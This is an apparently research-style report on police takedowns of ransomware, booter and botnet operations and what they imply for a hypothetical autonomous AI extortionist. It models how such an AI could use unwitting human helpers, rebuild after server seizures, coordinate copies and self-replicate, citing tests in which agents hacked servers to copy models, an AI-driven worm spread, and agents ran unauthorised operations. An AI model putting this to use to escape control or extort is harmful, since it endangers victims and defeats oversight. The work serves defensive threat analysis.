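KillSec is the most recent of these cases. Police in several countries began investigating it in early 2025 (Reddick, 2026, *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*). On 1 October 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a 16-year-old in Alicante. The Straits Times' *Spanish police arrest 16-year old leader of hacker group in Europe-wide probe* (2026) identifies the suspect as a Romanian national, and Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* describes a 16-year-old as the group's main operator.

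KillSec had launched around 1,000 attacks since 2024, and at least half had succeeded. Police searched eight homes in four countries and seized the leak site and five servers. *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures* (Muncaster, 2026) lists three suspects besides the administrator: a developer who had turned 18 that August, a negotiator and an affiliate.

The published accounts describe the results of the investigation but not the clue that led to the 16-year-old, so they don't show whether he made a beginner's mistake. The group had to make many contacts. According to Colón Dávila (2026), in *Cíber pirata arrestado ayer en Inglaterra extorsionó compañía de Puerto Rico*, a US indictment accuses another suspect, Fouad Eltibrizi, of chatting with victims and setting up wallets for their payments. Any extortionist needs a way to do both, but the acts alleged in an indictment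 may have little to do with how police found the suspect.

Dmitry Volkov, head of the security company Group-IB, argued that criminals can replace servers within weeks but cannot replace the people who build the platform and approve each attack. Group-IB took part in the operation, so it has an interest in presenting the arrests as decisive. Still, KillSec reportedly relied on a small core team, and removing that team may well end the group. The argument would not apply to an AI, because building software, approving attacks, negotiating and breaking into networks can all be done at a keyboard, and a new copy of the AI could take over from an old one.

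| Case | Published evidence | Type of exposure | Would police have found a flawless operator? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaBay's founder | Private email address in messages to users | Avoidable error | Probably not this way |
| Bitfinex launderers | Traced coins, gift cards and a file of keys | Both | Possibly, when it moved the money |
| Scattered Spider suspect | Gift cards for food delivery | Avoidable private spending | Not through the food |
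| Astamirov | Arrest in Arizona | Travel, for the arrest only | Identified perhaps, but not arrested there |
| LockBit's leader | Old accounts with no known link to his later nickname | Unknown | Possibly, through payments or partners |
| KillSec's alleged operator | No published account of the first lead | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why arrests are a poor sample

Even a much longer list of cases would leave out the criminals whom police never caught. If 20 of 100 operators were careless, and police caught half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones in a year, they would arrest 10 careless operators and 4 careful ones. Careless operators would then make up 71% of the arrests but only 20% of all operators. A careful operator's 5% risk each year would still add up to 19% over four years, which is about how long LockBit operated before Operation Cronos.

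Hindsight makes it harder to tell whether carelessness led to an arrest. Once police have named a suspect, anyone can search that person's old accounts for mistakes, and most people who have spent a decade online have made some. To learn whether reusing a password leads to arrest, researchers would need to know how many criminals reused passwords and got away with it.

Police also choose what to reveal, so published cases may make carelessness look more important than it was. Police lose nothing by disclosing an old email address, but an informer or a tracing method may still be useful against somebody else. In the passage of the AlphaBay complaint that The Daily Beast quotes, investigators "learned" of the address, with no mention of who told them.

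Some data do cover criminals who were still free. Cable and colleagues found that most ransomware addresses sent nothing to a mixer, but skipping the mixer is not always a mistake, since a criminal under Russian protection may not care who sees the transfer. Some LockBit affiliates apparently kept their old usernames there after Operation Cronos, which is stronger evidence of carelessness. They held at least 9% of the accounts in the database leaked in 2025, and others may have stayed under new names.

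A proper test could start from the records of LockBit's 194 affiliates. If police shared them, researchers could record which affiliates had reused names or addresses, then compare how often police identified these affiliates and the more careful ones. The study would miss criminals who never joined a big group, but it would include people whom police had not arrested.

### The people an AI might need

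An AI extortionist would have no old social media account or family, but it might need human helpers. Some sellers of servers and many cryptocurrency exchanges check customers' identities, and the AI might pay someone to pass these checks. It might also need people to turn cryptocurrency into cash or to install and repair hardware. These people could boast, overspend, travel or panic as other criminals do, so tactics that rely on such behavior would work on them.

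The information police could get from a helper would depend on the helper's job. Someone who lent the AI an identity might know only an account name and a chat address. Someone who moved money could show police where payments came from and where they went next. Someone who looked after the machines could lead police to the building. That would probably matter most, because losing the hardware would hurt the AI even if it did not fear arrest.

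Police might also persuade a helper to keep working while officers watched, which would be especially useful if the AI could not easily tell a frightened helper from a loyal one over chat. But an AI could give each helper a small task and tell none of them about the rest. Some might not know that they were working for an AI, or that the work was criminal. They would have less reason to keep quiet, though they would also know less that could help the police.

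Records kept by employers can also expose criminals. According to the indictment, Khoroshev demanded identity documents from some affiliates and kept them on servers that police later seized. He presumably wanted to guard against infiltrators or cheats. An AI that hired strangers would have the same reason to check their identities, and any files it kept could identify everyone it had hired if police found the server.

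An AI would probably need fewer people than a gang. Police identified at least four suspected members of KillSec, and software could in principle have done the main job of each. The AI might still need people occasionally, for example to open an account or replace a broken machine. Arresting a helper would then interrupt the operation but end it only if the AI could not find another.

### How careful are AI agents?

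80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes METR's May 2026 finding that agents could start small unauthorised operations inside AI companies but were bad at hiding them. This suggests that an AI extortionist built on those models would have made many mistakes too, even without a private life to cause them.

The break-in at Hugging Face two months later only partly supports this. The agents left a much fuller record than careful criminals would, but they began signing their messages soon after one agent impersonated another. This suggests that they can tighten their security quickly once they notice a problem. Neither fact shows how careful an escaped AI would be, because these agents were mainly trying to do well on a test and often seemed to be thinking about the scorer rather than the police.

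Not every mistake helps investigators. When JadePuffer's agent lost its decryption key, the error harmed the victim and the extortion business but did not reveal who had launched the attack.

AI agents may not stay clumsy. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours account, points out that companies badly want agents that can plan, notice their own failures and adjust. He expects agents to become good at strategy eventually, but doesn't know when. The skills that would help an agent run a long business project would probably also help it run a long crime.

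### One mistake in many copies

Copies of an AI may all make the same mistake, just as they may all make the same choice about informing. If 100 unconnected gangs each have a 10% chance this year of making a mistake that exposes them, on average ten will be exposed. If 100 copies of an AI always act alike and face the same 10% chance, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will be exposed and a 90% chance that none will.

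Real copies fall somewhere in between, because language models choose their words partly at random and each copy sees different information. In Anthropic's branch-naming experiment, most but not all agents picked the same name. A mistake caused by a model's habits would probably recur in many copies, while one caused by an odd reply from one victim's server might happen only once.

Even a harmless habit could help investigators if it linked several attacks. NeroWolfe's shared email address linked more than a dozen forum accounts. Copies of an AI might likewise write the same unusual code, or reuse a contact address as JadePuffer's agent did in its two ransom notes.

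Such a habit could also mislead investigators. Thousands of people, criminal or not, may use the same open-weight model, and its coding style would appear in all their projects. Investigators could use that style to identify the model behind an attack, but not who was running it or where. A contact address or a wallet would be much stronger evidence, because unrelated users would rarely share one. Even a wallet can mislead, though, as in JadePuffer's June note, which gave a well-known example address.

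An AI that noticed a mistake could correct it in every copy within minutes, while members of a gang tend to learn separately and some never do. But correcting a mistake doesn't erase the records that other people already hold. For example, investigators learned what was in AlphaBay's welcome emails two years after they were sent.

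## How quickly do ransomware operations rebuild after their servers are seized?

Ransomware groups usually have servers running again within days of a seizure. They take much longer to get back to their old number of victims, and some never do. Ransomware as a whole has kept growing because other groups take on the affiliates and attack in their place.

The table covers some of the better-documented recent cases. StealC, Lumma and DanaBot are malware services, not ransomware groups. They steal passwords or provide access to networks, and ransomware gangs can use either.

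| Seizure | Servers back | Victim numbers back | Who gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALPHV, December 2023 | Within days | Unclear; it closed in March 2024 | LockBit, then RansomHub |
| LockBit, February 2024 | 5 days | Not by December 2024 | RansomHub, among others |
| Lumma, May 2025 | Within days | Nearly, by July 2025 | Unclear |
| DanaBot, May 2025 | About 6 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| BlackSuit, July 2025 | No known return | Already low before the seizure | INC and Chaos, both active beforehand |
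| StealC, June 2026 | By November at the latest | Unknown | Vidar, which was already ahead |
| KillSec, autumn 2026 | No known return | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| StealC, November 2026 | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say |

### LockBit after February 2024

Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, checked LockBit's leak site every six hours for 532 days, from June 2023 to December 2024, and recorded 1,856 victims. The site went down on 19 February 2024, and LockBit had a new one running five days later. A separate server with stolen data from about 700 victims had stayed online throughout, so the group did not have to rebuild everything.

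The study describes LockBit's infrastructure as weaker after the operation, but its figures are mixed. The leak site had nine web addresses before the operation, seven just after, 20 in August and seven again by the end of the year. Over the same period, the portal for negotiating with victims went from seven addresses to 27. All the leak-site addresses showed the same content, so these counts are weak evidence of how many servers LockBit had.

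The number of victims is a better guide to recovery. On 10 May, days after police named its leader, LockBit posted a burst of new victims and relisted some old ones. New listings levelled off after arrests in August and fell sharply after police arrested four more people on 1 October. The timing suggests that the arrests did more lasting damage than the loss of the servers, though competition from other groups could also have contributed to the decline.

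Even the early listings overstated the recovery, since most came from old attacks. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* reports only one small cluster of new LockBit attacks, aimed at South Korea, in the three weeks after the operation. In one negotiation from this period, the attacker asked for just $2,800.

After the seizure, LockBit's revenue fell further than its number of claimed victims. *Inside LockBit* cites a Chainalysis estimate that revenue dropped by almost 80%. Intel 471's count of claimed victims fell by 43%, but it covers only the first few months.

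Victims may also have become slower to pay. LockBit lists each victim with a countdown, and if it removes a name before the countdown ends, the victim may have paid. Before the operation, LockBit removed many names more than ten days early, but afterwards almost all the removals came in the last five days. Pa Pa and colleagues think victims had begun to doubt LockBit's threats and were waiting to see what happened. But Trend Micro suspects that LockBit listed some victims without having any new data from them, then removed their names just before it had to publish something. That would produce the same pattern even if victims behaved as before.

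The operation did interrupt LockBit's trade in stolen data. Before the operation, LockBit's leak site had offered to sell or delete the data of 83 victims, at an average price of about $905,000. Of these victims, 77 never reappeared on the site. The other six were listed again without a price, and LockBit probably published their data for free.

LockBit also kept developing its ransomware. It was already working on a complete rewrite when police seized its servers, and it released version 4.0 in early 2025 and version 5.0 that September. Its income did not recover in 2024 despite the new servers, and it is unclear how much the later versions have helped.

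### ALPHV, BlackSuit and StealC

ALPHV returned even faster than LockBit. Its leak site was on Tor, an anonymising network where whoever holds an address's private key controls that address. The FBI seized the site on 19 December 2023, but ALPHV apparently still had a copy of the key. It briefly took the address back, declared the site "unseized" and directed visitors to a new one. Arete's *ALPHV/BlackCat Disruption* reports more than 20 victims on the new site by 16 January. The portal for negotiating with victims took longer to return. It went offline in early December and came back late that month, and some affiliates used email or a chat app in the meantime.

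Other ALPHV affiliates seem to have left. LockBit was openly recruiting them, and Trend Micro found that 20 affiliates registered with LockBit in December 2023, compared with 173 over the previous 18 months, or slightly under ten a month. ALPHV had working servers again, but within three months its leaders had cheated an affiliate and shut the group down.

BlackSuit's members had moved to other operations before police seized the group's site in July 2025. Its attacks had dropped off in December 2024, and former members had appeared in a new group, Chaos, as early as February 2025. In CyberScoop's *Details emerge on BlackSuit ransomware takedown*, Yelisey Boguslavskiy of the security company RedSense says that members had mostly been using the ransomware of another group, INC. Victims had learned of BlackSuit's links to older Russian gangs and were refusing to pay for fear of breaking sanctions,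 so the damage to its reputation had already achieved much of what police wanted from the seizure.

StealC was also in decline before police seized its servers on 24 June 2026. The service cost criminals about $300 a month and copied passwords and other data from infected computers. SpyCloud's *Peers Held, StealC Didn't* reports that it was infecting around 9,500 victims a day at its peak in January, but only 389 a day in the month before the seizure. Competitors had released better products, and researchers had published flaws in StealC's control panel. After the seizure, the average fell to 162 a day while rival services held steady, so the seizure probably caused that final drop. But SpyCloud estimates that the seizure had prevented only about 900 infections by 5 July.

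According to Proofpoint, the June action targeted 296 servers and 66 domains used by StealC and Amadey, a program that often installed StealC. By November, StealC had rebuilt enough for police to dismantle another 102 servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Nobody has published infection figures for the months in between, so it is unclear whether StealC's customers returned.

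Similar services have recovered at very different speeds. Recorded Future (2025) says Lumma, another password stealer, rebuilt its infrastructure within days of a police operation in May 2025. Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown* says it was operating at nearly its old level by July. Police had seized more than 2,300 of its domains, but Lumma's operators said their central server had been wiped, not seized. DanaBot took much longer, returning after six months, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation*.

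The seizure of KillSec's servers is too recent to judge whether or how quickly the group will rebuild. Police also took 110 terabytes of data, according to WinFuture's *Erfolg für deutsche Ermittler* (2026).

### The takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites

The best measurements of recovery after a seizure come from booters rather than ransomware. Booters are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a victim's website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Police from several countries seized the domain names of 48 booters on 14 December 2022 and of 11 booters on 5 May 2023. Nine of those 11 had already lost a domain in December. The UK's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register.

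Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, could follow what happened next unusually closely because police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page the researchers hosted. They also had four records of attacks: two from networks of decoy machines, one from the security company NETSCOUT, and one from booters' own published attack totals.

After the first wave of seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. After the second wave, all 11 came back, in a median of 42 hours. The sites seized in the first wave had been getting 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements settled at about 5,000. By September 2023, all the old and new sites together were getting about 4,000 a day.

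To estimate the effect on attacks, Vu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals. In simplified form, it is

expected attacks = exp(trend + season + *w* × takedown)

"Takedown" is 1 in the weeks when the operation might have had an effect and 0 in other weeks. For one decoy network, *w* was about −0.50. Since *e*^−0.50 is 0.61, there were about 39% fewer attacks than expected. The same calculation gives a fall of 43% for the other decoy network and 13% for the booters' own totals. For NETSCOUT, it gives a fall of 16%, counting only the type of attack that booters are best known for.

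The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four records. The fall after the first wave may partly reflect Christmas, when attacks often dip. The two biggest booters, which carried out over half of all attacks by the booters' own figures, survived both waves, and new small sites made up for those that had gone.

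Police took the booters' domain names, which are easier to replace than servers full of data, so a ransomware group that lost its servers would probably need longer to get back online. But the study shows that a site can return in a day and still lose most of its customers, and that this loss may barely affect the total number of attacks.

### The trade recovers even when groups do not

Ransomware follows much the same pattern. TechRadar's *Takedowns and arrests didn't slow down ransomware in 2025* cites counts by the security company Emsisoft. Claimed victims rose from about 5,400 in 2023 to over 8,000 in 2025, while the number of active groups rose from about 70 to between 126 and 141. The average therefore fell from about 77 claimed victims per group a year to around 60.

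The security company Malwarebytes found that about 50 new groups appeared and 30 left in each of the previous three years, according to The Record's *Ransomware gang takedowns causing explosion of new, smaller groups*. Police cannot have caused most of those exits, since Meurs and colleagues found only seven groups that ended after police interventions in more than four years. The ten most active groups' share of attacks fell from 69% in 2022 to about 50%.

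Ransomware activity shows no sign of falling in 2026. NCC Group counted 894 cases in July, which would be nearly 11,000 over a year at that rate, although July was a peak and the company counts differently from Emsisoft. Arete identified 31 named groups in October, its highest monthly figure of the year. It also noted that the arrest of a suspected senior member of Qilin had not yet noticeably affected the group's activity.

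These counts of claimed victims are inflated because some affiliates now offer the same stolen data on several leak sites. The trade might have grown faster without police action. But the figures show that shutting down LockBit, ALPHV and other large groups was not enough to make ransomware shrink.

### Which part of rebuilding is slowest?

A ransomware group that loses its servers may have to replace them, restore its software, regain access to victims' networks, recruit people and repair its reputation. In the cases above, software was the easiest to restore. LockBit still had its code, and new groups can start with code that others have leaked. Servers usually took days to replace.

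It is harder to measure how quickly groups regain access to victims. Allan Liska of Recorded Future told The Record that small groups can still buy access from brokers, and that most of the other tools they need are free or pirated. But a bad reputation can make access harder to buy. In the weeks after Operation Cronos, Trend Micro saw one broker advertise access to a network and refuse to deal with anyone from LockBit. Another complained of losing a payment because of the disruption.

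People and reputation took the longest to rebuild, at least for LockBit. The group removed affiliates who had not brought in any ransoms and started asking new ones for a deposit. Yet when a hacker published its database in 2025, *Inside LockBit* found that 62 of the 75 accounts were labelled "newbie" and only five "verified". More than a year after the seizure, LockBit had many affiliates, but apparently few were experienced.

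Trend Micro argues that reputation matters more to ransomware groups than to sellers of other malware, because a buyer can see whether malware works, while an affiliate has to trust the operator. Lumma's quick recovery fits this argument, but StealC fits it less well. Some StealC customers probably left because researchers had shown that its control panel was insecure.

Besides seizing LockBit's servers, police mocked the group, named its leader and arrested affiliates. Those other actions would have made recruitment harder, so LockBit's case can't show how slow recruitment would be after a seizure alone.

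### An estimate for an AI with backups

Suppose an autonomous AI extortionist does its own break-ins, and police seize its leak site, negotiation portal and the machines it attacks from. Suppose also that the AI keeps running elsewhere, with backups of its software, decryption keys and stolen data. The times below are rough assumptions based partly on the cases above.

| Step | LockBit or similar cases | AI with backups and no affiliates |
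| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers | 1 to 5 days | 3 days |
| Software | Little delay | A few hours |
| Access to new victims | Unclear | 7 days |
| People | More than a year | No delay |
| First new ransom | Unclear | 14 days of negotiation |
| Reputation with victims | Months or longer | Months or longer |

The one-week estimate for gaining access is based on Sela's card-theft case, in which AI agents compromised at least 27 companies in less than a week. If the steps happen one after another, the AI would receive its first new ransom about 24 days after the seizure. If it still had access to networks from earlier break-ins, it could skip that week and be paid after about 17 days.

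An AI extortionist's main advantage would come once its servers were back online. LockBit was back online in five days but still had to win back affiliates, whereas an AI without affiliates to win back could attack as many companies as before.

An AI extortionist would still need victims to trust its promises. If the seized servers held evidence that it had broken them, and this halved what victims were willing to pay, the AI might make up the difference by attacking twice as many companies. It would mostly need more computing power to do that, while a human gang would need more affiliates.

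The AI would take much longer to rebuild than estimated if its backups were on the seized servers, or if police also found the machines that run the model. It would take less time than estimated if it kept spare servers ready. Some booters already kept unused domain names in reserve to use after a seizure.

### When repeated seizures cost more than rebuilding earns

A quick recovery is worth less if police soon strike again. Suppose the AI earns *y* dollars a day when it is working, needs *d* days to recover, and pays *K* dollars to rebuild, including any money it lost in the seizure. If police strike every *T* days, rebuilding pays only if

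*y* × (*T* − *d*) > *K*

If the AI loses $200,000 per seizure, takes 24 days to recover and then earns $10,000 a day, it needs more than 44 days between seizures to make a profit. It would lose money if police seized its servers every six weeks. But if each seizure cost it only $5,000 in server rent, it would need just over 24.5 days. Police therefore gain a lot by taking money along with the servers. In the June 2026 action against StealC and other malware, they restricted access to €41 million in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*).

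The two StealC seizures were about 141 days apart. If police seized an AI's servers that often and it needed 24 days to recover each time, it would lose only about 17% of its working time. Police would have to seize its servers every 48 days to halve its working time.

Criminals can also get better at recovering. After the first wave of booter seizures, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site was eight hours. For the nine booters that police seized twice, the median was one hour after the second seizure. An AI could probably automate most of this work after the first seizure.

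However, Carsten Meywirth, head of the cybercrime department at Germany's federal police, told reporters that anyone who rebuilds after a police operation "leaves new leads that we will pursue". Police traced StealC's rebuilt network to Virtualine, a hosting company that catered to criminals and that the FBI had seized in October. The November action against StealC brought no arrests, so there is no public sign yet that these leads have led police to the people behind it.

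The most damaging lead against an AI would be one that showed police where its model and backups were. If each rebuild gave police an independent 10% chance of finding this out, they would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of doing so within seven rebuilds. The AI could lower its risk by changing hosting companies and payment methods each time, but it would still have to rent the new servers from somebody.

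## Would the methods used against botnets work on an AI spread over many machines?

Most methods against botnets attack the channel that carries orders to infected machines. If every copy of an AI held its own model files, the AI would not need such a channel, so defenders would have to remove copies faster than they spread. In published tests, AI agents have copied themselves from machine to machine, but only onto machines that researchers had left easy to break into.

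A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Criminals use botnets to steal passwords, send spam and install ransomware. The infected machines, called bots, regularly contact a command server to get the criminal's instructions.

### From seized servers to generated names

The simplest way to break a botnet is to seize its command server. The bots keep trying to connect but receive no commands. Defenders learn more by sinkholing, which means redirecting the bots to a server that defenders run, usually by taking over the domain name that the bots look up. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) describes how sinkholes let researchers measure the spread of Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, and helped some internet providers identify infected machines. But a sinkholed machine is still infected,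 and the criminals could control it again if it reconnected to them.

Conficker's creators designed its command servers to be hard to take over. Every day, each infected machine calculated a new list of domain names, 250 for each of the worm's first two versions, and tried to contact all of them. The creators could run the same calculation ahead of time and register only a few names, as Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) explains, while defenders had to block all 500.

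Researchers began by buying the names before the criminals could. Continuing would have cost thousands of dollars a day, according to CircleID (2009), so security companies and the organisations that run domain names formed a working group to block the names. The Conficker Working Group (2010) considered the effort very successful against these versions. But in February 2009 nearly a million machines received a new version, which generated 50,000 names a day from 1 April.

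Each machine tried only 500 of those 50,000 names, so it had a 1% chance of trying any given name. If defenders missed 50 names, or one in a thousand, and the criminals registered them all, about 40% of machines (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would reach a criminal server that day. The group therefore had to block almost every name. By that November it had more than 300 member organisations and was sending lists of names months ahead to 110 operators of domain endings, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009).

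The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that a later version deleted itself in May 2009 but left this peer-to-peer network in place. Defenders could not use their sinkholes to remove the worm, because Conficker accepted only files signed with its authors' secret key.

### Peer-to-peer networks and removal commands

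GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords and spread ransomware, used a peer-to-peer network from the start. Each bot kept a list of other bots and received commands through them, so no single server was essential. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners fed the bots false entries until their lists pointed to machines that defenders ran. They also took control of the automatically generated domain names that the bots used as a backup. A month later the US Department of Justice said that nearly all the active bots were communicating only with the government's server. Internet providers and owners had cleaned about 31% of the infected machines.

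The operators of the Glupteba botnet stored backup server addresses in the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of bitcoin payments. A bot that lost its command server looked there for the encrypted address of a new one, in transactions from certain wallets. Google and several hosting companies disrupted the botnet's servers in December 2021, but they could not delete the transactions or stop the operators from adding more.

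Police can sometimes use a botnet's own controls to clean the infected machines. After seizing Emotet's servers in January 2021, they sent the bots a file through the botnet's update system. The file cut the bots off from the criminals, and that April it removed Emotet. The operators still rebuilt the botnet, with the help of computers that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected.

The FBI did much the same to Qakbot in August 2023. It had obtained the keys Qakbot used to protect its messages, so it could lock out the operators and order the bots to download a removal program. But it did not arrest the operators, and US prosecutors later alleged that Qakbot's leader had kept attacking companies by other means.

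The figures below for the older botnets come mostly from the US Department of Justice and Google. The Conficker figures come from *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, an account from early 2009.

| Botnet | Main method | Machines | Did it return? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker, 2009 | Blocking generated names | 2 million to over 10 million infected; blocking cleaned none | Its peer-to-peer network never went away |
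| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | False entries in bots' lists | 500,000 to 1 million, nearly all cut off | A new version appeared within weeks, but the old network did not recover |
| Emotet, 2021 | Removal through its update system | Over 1.6 million infected in the preceding months | Yes, after ten months |
| Glupteba, 2021 | Disrupting servers and accounts | About 1 million infected; 78% fewer afterwards | Yes, by June 2022 |
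| Qakbot, 2023 | Removal command | Over 700,000 | On a small scale, within four months |

Emotet and Qakbot show the limits of cleaning infected machines while a botnet's operators stay free. With an autonomous AI extortionist, however, the copies would also be the operators. Deleting every copy would leave nobody to rebuild the network, but a single surviving copy might be enough to restart it.

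### Gootloader and the law on remote removal

Gootloader needed a different kind of clean-up because it relied on other people's websites. Criminals hacked sites that ran WordPress, a common program for building websites, and used them to offer fake legal documents that contained the malware. Ransomware gangs then used the infected computers to get into companies. The US Department of Justice linked Gootloader to at least 25,000 infected computers, 44 American ransomware victims and about $28.8 million in losses since 2018.

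Otto reports that in November 2026, police took down 14 Gootloader servers and 218 domains and cleaned 681 hacked websites in the same operation that hit StealC. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that US authorities removed the malware from more than 100 servers. Both counts may be right, since one server can host many websites and police in other countries did some of the work. The authorities also advised WordPress users to change their passwords and install security updates. Otherwise, criminals could hack a cleaned site again in the same way.

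Removing malware remotely means changing software on computers that belong to innocent people, so police need legal authority. For GameOver Zeus, an American court let the FBI redirect the bots and record their addresses, but the FBI did not look at what was on the machines. For Qakbot, the FBI obtained a warrant to send the removal program. Such warrants had become much easier to get after a 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure, which lets one judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Before the change, a warrant usually covered only one district.

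These powers are narrow. The Qakbot warrant did not let the FBI remove any other malware. An American warrant also has no force abroad, so the FBI worked with police in several European countries.

The best precedent for deleting copies of an AI is probably a smaller operation from April 2021, when the FBI got a warrant to enter hundreds of hacked email servers and delete the tools that intruders had left there. In many cases it did this before the owners knew. The FBI did not fix the security hole that had let the intruders in. A similar warrant might cover AI copies on hacked machines. If an AI had rented its machines, police would probably go to the hosting company instead.

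### AI agents that copy themselves

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of 32 AI systems could make a working copy of themselves on a machine they already had access to. In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a test in which agents also had to break into the machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents were told to hack a server and set up a working copy of a model there. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, extract a password, take control of the machine, transfer the model files and agent software, and start the model. The run counted as a success if the copy then answered a query.

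| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
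| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | None |

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is its success rate at installing a Qwen model, not at copying itself. The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen because they had no access to their own models' files, which are on their makers' servers. Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Leaving out refusals makes sense because anyone who controls an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

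Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The model hacked the second machine and copied itself there, that copy did the same to the third, and the next copy reached the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and each exploited a different kind of flaw. The test shows that repeated copying is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each hop had a 33% chance of success, about 4% of attempts would complete all three.

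The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored a login password where the web application could reveal it. The prompt also named the target, and every target had suitable hardware, whereas an agent on the open internet would first have to find such a machine.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, gave their agent more to work out. They released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 Linux machines, Windows machines and smart devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, taking about five days to reach half the network. But these machines had no defences either, and every one had at least one flaw the worm could exploit.

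### What defenders could attack instead

Some AI copies would still depend on a central server. If each copy calls a company's model over the internet, the company can stop them all by cutting off access. A self-contained copy runs its own model and can choose its next step without outside instructions. Police would have no command server to seize and no generated domain names to block, and a removal command would work only if the copy accepted it.

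Defenders could still close the security holes that let the AI spread. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, attributes the decline of internet worms to several changes, including faster patching, organised sinkholing and less uniform systems. Variety among systems probably gives less protection against an AI than against an ordinary worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks and fails on machines that lack the flaws they exploit. The Toronto worm devised a separate attack for each machine. It could also read about flaws published after its model's training, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with such flaws.

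Patching one flaw would therefore not stop such a worm, but defenders would have more time because it needed hundreds of model queries per target, while ordinary worms can attack at network speed. Guan and colleagues also point out that every machine in their test could reach every other. Splitting a company's network into sections that can't freely contact one another would limit how far a copy could spread.

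The hardware is another weak point. Large language models run best on GPUs, specialised processors that most office computers lack. In the Toronto network, only five machines counted as having one. The worm was designed to use copies on the other 28 to extend its reach, while the GPU machines ran the model for them. If defenders found and seized the GPU machines, the remaining copies would have no model to use. This would be much like seizing a botnet's command servers, although the worm could set up a replacement wherever it found another GPU.

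Copies of an AI extortionist would also have reasons to communicate. Without contact, two copies might lock the same company's data and demand separate ransoms, which would make both demands less believable. Defenders could attack a shared channel, as they did with GameOver Zeus. Planting false entries would work less well if the copies signed their messages, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack soon began to do. The copies could also leave messages on a blockchain, as Glupteba's operators did. Nobody could delete those messages, but defenders who knew where to look could see when new ones appeared and might trace the payments behind them.

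### Large files, scarce machines and noisy transfers

Experts who spoke to Live Science were sceptical that AI self-replication would soon work outside a laboratory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present, because it needs so much computing power. According to the article, moving such large files around a monitored company network would also probably look suspicious.

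File size is the weakest of these objections. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's test was about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter would be about 13.5 gigabytes and take less than two minutes to send. Size matters more for the strongest models, but an extortionist may not need one of those.

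The transfers are conspicuous, but a machine that can run a large model often belongs to an organisation that regularly moves such files. Palisade's agents also varied their methods, and some downloaded the model from Hugging Face, as many legitimate users do every day. A similar transfer from a hospital's file server would be much easier to spot. The Toronto worm left other signs too, such as repeated connections on unusual ports and the same stolen passwords appearing on many machines. Its makers deliberately didn't teach it to hide, so a criminal's version would probably leave fewer signs.

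The scarcity of suitable machines is a more serious obstacle. Air and colleagues think finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and hack is probably the main bottleneck. An AI could rent machines instead, but it would have to pay for them and deal with a hosting company.

The AI might also learn to use weaker hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices. They think small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices. One small model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a network of eight simulated Android devices, a larger model, GLM-5.2, directed the copying and reached all eight in four of five trials.

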